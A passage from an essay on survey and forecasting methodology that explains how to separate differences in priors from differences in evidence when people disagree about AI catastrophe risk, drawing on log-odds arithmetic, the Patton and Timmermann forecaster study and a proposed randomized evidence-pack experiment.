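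Log-odds magnify differences between probabilities near zero, where people's estimates are least reliable. The lowest estimate among the skeptics was one in a billion at the start of that study and one in a million at the end. That 10-bit change is larger than the gap between the two groups' medians, but it would hardly affect anyone's decisions. An answer of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity. Researchers who use log-odds should therefore report medians, which one extreme answer can't move far, and let people answer in the form "1 in 10,000".

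Broad answer categories make measurements on both scales less accurate. Kestin and Soares gave their Harvard audience seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", and used the middle of each range in their calculations. Moving up from the lowest range therefore counts as 10 points or 2.5 bits, while moving up from the middle range counts as 20 points or 1.2 bits. If Ana's report applied to their question, it would move Carl from 1% to 5.7%, which is in the next range. Someone at 0.1% would move to 0.6% after reading it, and the survey would record no change, even though both people had moved equally far in log-odds.

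### The same split for a group

For a whole group, we can write each person's log-odds L as the sum of a prior part π and an evidence part e. The spread of opinion, measured as a variance (the average squared distance from the mean), is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(L)=\mathrm{Var}(\pi)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,e)$$

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if people who started out more worried also have more worrying evidence, negative if they have less, and zero if the two are unrelated.

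Imagine 100 people, half with Ana's prior of 10% and half with Carl's prior of 1%. Exactly half of the 100 have read the report, and everyone gives it a likelihood ratio of 6. How much the spread changes when the others read it depends on who had already done so:

| Who has read the report | Variance now | Variance once everyone has read it |
|---|---|---|
| half of each group | 4.66 | 2.99 |
| only those who started at 10% | 9.13 | 2.99 |
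| only those who started at 1% | 0.19 | 2.99 |

If reading the report is unrelated to people's priors, the covariance is zero and the variance is the sum of one part due to reading and one part due to priors. Circulating the report reduces the variance by 36%, and the other 64% comes from the priors.

If only the more worried half have read the report, circulating it would reduce the variance by 67%. Giving everyone the same prior instead, without circulating the report, would reduce the variance by 82%. These percentages add up to far more than 100 because almost half of the variance is covariance between priors and information, which either change would remove. There is no fact about how much of that covariance is due to information and how much to priors.

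An information gap can also hide a difference in priors, as in the last row. The people who started at 1% have read the report and are now at 5.7%, while the others haven't read it and are still at 10%. In a survey, the two groups would seem to nearly agree. If the second group then read the report, they would move to 40%, and the variance would be about 16 times as large.

A researcher can't tell which row applies from a survey that asks only for credences, because each answer is the sum of the two parts. The link Field found between familiarity with AI safety and worry has the same problem, since worried people may simply have read more. Asking people what they believed before they read anything doesn't help much, since few would remember. Randomly assigning what people read is more reliable, because it makes their reading unrelated to their priors.

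### What economists have learned from forecasts alone

Economists usually can't control what professional forecasters read, but they can look for the source of the forecasters' differences in the forecasts themselves. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, used forecasts of American economic growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008. On average, about 26 forecasters took part. They forecast each year's figures every month, from 24 months before the year ended until one month before, so the event stayed the same as it came closer.

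Suppose one forecaster has private information that the economy is doing unusually well this month. This should change her forecast for the next few months more than her forecast for two years from now, because growth tends to return to its average. In Patton and Timmermann's example, less than a third of such a signal remains after 24 months. If forecasters differed only in their private information, their long-range forecasts would be close together. But the standard deviation of the growth forecasts was 0.42 percentage points 24 months ahead, 0.38 at 12 months and 0.07 at one month. The forecasters seem to have had different ideas of what normal growth was.

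In the economists' model, a forecast is a weighted average of the forecaster's belief about the long-run average, μ, and a forecast z* based on current data:

$$\text{forecast}=w\,\mu+(1-w)\,z^{*}$$

The weight w shrinks as the event approaches and the data become more informative. Patton and Timmermann's model fitted the growth forecasts almost as well when they left out the differences in private information, but it fitted badly at all but the shortest horizons when they left out the differences in μ. Optimists also tended to remain optimists. In forecasts made more than a year ahead, a forecaster in the most optimistic third on growth had a 66% chance of being there again the following year, compared with the 33% we would expect if positions changed at random.

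This is good evidence that priors matter among people who follow the same official statistics, but it doesn't show that private information was unimportant. The model's estimates of how much private information differed are very imprecise. For inflation, the estimate is 0.49 with a standard error of 14, and the model failed a test of how well it fits the inflation data. Also, a "prior" in this model is any lasting belief a forecaster has about the long run. It could come from the forecaster's statistical model or the period over which they average past growth, and Patton and Timmermann can't tell these apart with so few years of data.

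A rival explanation is that forecasters have imperfect information. *Fundamental disagreement* (Andrade, Crump and colleagues, 2014) found that forecasters differ even about the very long run. The further ahead they forecast, the less they disagree about growth and the more they disagree about the central bank's interest rate. The paper shows that models in which people merely have imperfect information can match these facts, provided that people have to work out which changes are temporary and which are lasting, and take account of how the variables affect one another. So a wide spread in long-range forecasts doesn't prove that forecasters have different priors.

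It would be even weaker evidence about AI risk. The economists' argument relies on growth returning to its average, so that a private fact about today matters less and less for later years. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no known average to return to. A laboratory's private discovery about how its models behave might matter more for 2100 than for next month. There are also no forecasts from one month before the event to compare with the long-range ones.

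A researcher could still test whether a difference persists by asking the same people about many smaller events, such as whether each of twenty new systems will go outside its scope in testing. If Ana gives a higher probability than Carl every time, their difference doesn't come from one report about one system. But it might come from information Carl lacks, if Ana works at the laboratory and he doesn't.

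### A study that could separate the two

A study could measure all four kinds of disagreement by combining steps from earlier research with some new ones. In the table, "used" marks a step taken in at least one of the AI risk studies by Field, Rosenberg and colleagues, or Kestin and Soares, and "proposal" marks a suggestion that goes beyond them.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
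| fix the event and its assumptions | people answer different questions | used |
| allow "no view" | people make up a number | proposal |
| list what each person has seen | double counting, confidential facts | used for topics; proposal for documents and secrets |
| ask for a guess at the other side's credence | an unnoticed difference passes for a knowing one | proposal |
| give a random half a common evidence pack | outside news, worried people having read more | random texts used; proposal for a pack chosen by both sides |
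| ask again in private | pressure to conform, unnoticed dropout | used |
| test understanding | people receive evidence without taking it in | used |
| follow up weeks later | effects that soon fade | proposal |

A question about AI risk has to specify what people should assume as well as which event it covers. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Some participants in the adversarial collaboration became less worried because governments had begun to respond, but they would have had little reason to under that assumption.

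Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that didn't include this assumption. The researchers' median answer was 5%, while the Harvard audience's median before the talk was in the range around 50%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of that gap may reflect the added assumption rather than disagreement. Asking about a near-term event, such as what one system will do in one test, would also help because whoever runs the survey would soon find out who was right.

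People then need a way to say that they have never considered the question, or that they have considered it and can't decide. Those who give a number should say how firmly they hold it. The Harvard audience rated its confidence from 1, a pure guess, to 5, a firm and unchangeable view, and averaged 2.7 before the talk. Confidence rose most among the people who knew little about the subject, by 0.8 points on average. A rating like this helps to distinguish a guess like Ben's from an estimate like Dora's, which is based on a hundred runs. Lohn's questions about the strength of the evidence on each side would do so more precisely.

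Next, the researcher must find out what people already know. Field asked people how well they knew certain terms before showing them a text, which is safer than asking afterwards. But someone can know a term without having seen a particular piece of evidence. It would be more useful to show people a list of specific documents, including one invented title to catch those who claim to have read everything. For each document, the researcher should ask whether they read it or are relying on someone who did. Otherwise an analyst may count the same document twice.

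The researcher can also ask whether people know something relevant that they aren't free to share, and what probability they would give if they had only public information. Suppose a laboratory employee puts the risk at 5% but would put it at 2% without a confidential fact. The fact multiplies her odds by about 2.6, so the researcher learns how strong the evidence is without learning what it is. Her employer may not allow her to reveal even that much, so it would be safer to collect these answers anonymously and publish only totals for a large group.

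Before anyone sees new evidence, each side guesses the other's median credence. If the skeptics think that worried people are at 3% when they are really at 40%, the skeptics are unaware of most of the difference between the two sides. The researcher could then tell a random half of the participants the true figure. If Carl raises his credence after hearing only that people like Ana are at 40%, he is deferring to them, but if he raises it only after reading the report, he is responding to evidence. Researchers can't distinguish these two effects if they give everyone the figure and the report at the same time.

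The evidence pack matters most. In the adversarial collaboration, only the skeptics had preparatory reading. Here, a random half of the participants from both sides would read the same pack. Each side would choose half of the pages and explain how it chose them, to keep the pack from being one-sided. The other participants would read something equally long on an unrelated aspect of AI, like the magazine article in Field's experiment.

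Comparing skeptics who read the pack with skeptics who don't separates the pack's effect from the effect of outside news. Suppose that skeptics who read it go from 1% to 5.7%, while those who don't go from 1% to 2% because of outside news. The readers' total rise is 2.58 bits, of which the news accounts for 1.01 and the pack for 1.57, a likelihood ratio of about 3. If the worried group stays at 40% throughout, the gap is 5.03 bits without the pack and 3.46 with it, so the pack removes 31% of the gap. This measures only the effect of the pack, not of everything that one side knows and the other doesn't.

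Such a study would need many more people than the 22 in the adversarial collaboration. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 bits, the study would need about 25 skeptics in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1.57 bits from the pack at the usual 5% significance level. To detect an effect of half a bit, it would need about 250 in each half. Few studies could pay 500 skeptics to spend 80 hours each on the subject, so researchers would have to choose between testing a few people thoroughly and testing many people on a short pack. The short pack is probably better for a narrow event, because a few documents may contain most of the relevant information.

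When the researcher asks for credences again, the survey should use the same wording and ask for exact numbers, and people should answer alone, away from any speaker. Some people will leave before the second survey. At Harvard, 129 people answered before the talk, and 40 of them didn't answer afterwards. The average rise among the 89 who answered both times was 6.4 points, but it would have been only 4.4 among all 129 if the other 40 hadn't changed their minds. In a randomized study, the researcher should also check whether more people leave one group than the other.

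To find out how strong people found the evidence about the nearby event, the researcher can then ask how many of 100 systems that go outside their scope would receive a report like the one in the pack, and how many of 100 systems that don't. Ana would say 60 and 10, a likelihood ratio of 6. Someone who says 60 and 30 has a likelihood ratio of 2 and disagrees with her about the report. Someone who agrees with her about both numbers but still gives the event a 6% chance started from a different prior. People could hardly answer such a question about catastrophes, because they can observe only one world.

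The answers mean little if people didn't understand what they read. Rosenberg and colleagues had each side list the other's best arguments and then compared the lists. A stricter proposed test would mix the skeptics' summaries of the worried side's case with summaries written by worried people, and ask other worried people to identify which ones the skeptics wrote. If they can't, the skeptics understand the arguments well enough to pass for people who accept them.

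The last step is to ask everyone again some weeks later. Field notes that he didn't assess how stable people's changes were over time, and Kestin and Soares report no later survey either. If the half that read the pack has gone back to giving the same estimates as the other half, the pack had no lasting effect on what people believe. A later survey can also account for secrets that have since come out. When a laboratory publishes an incident that some of its employees had known about, only people who hadn't known should change their estimates. If their change closes the gap between the two groups, the apparent difference in priors was a difference in information.
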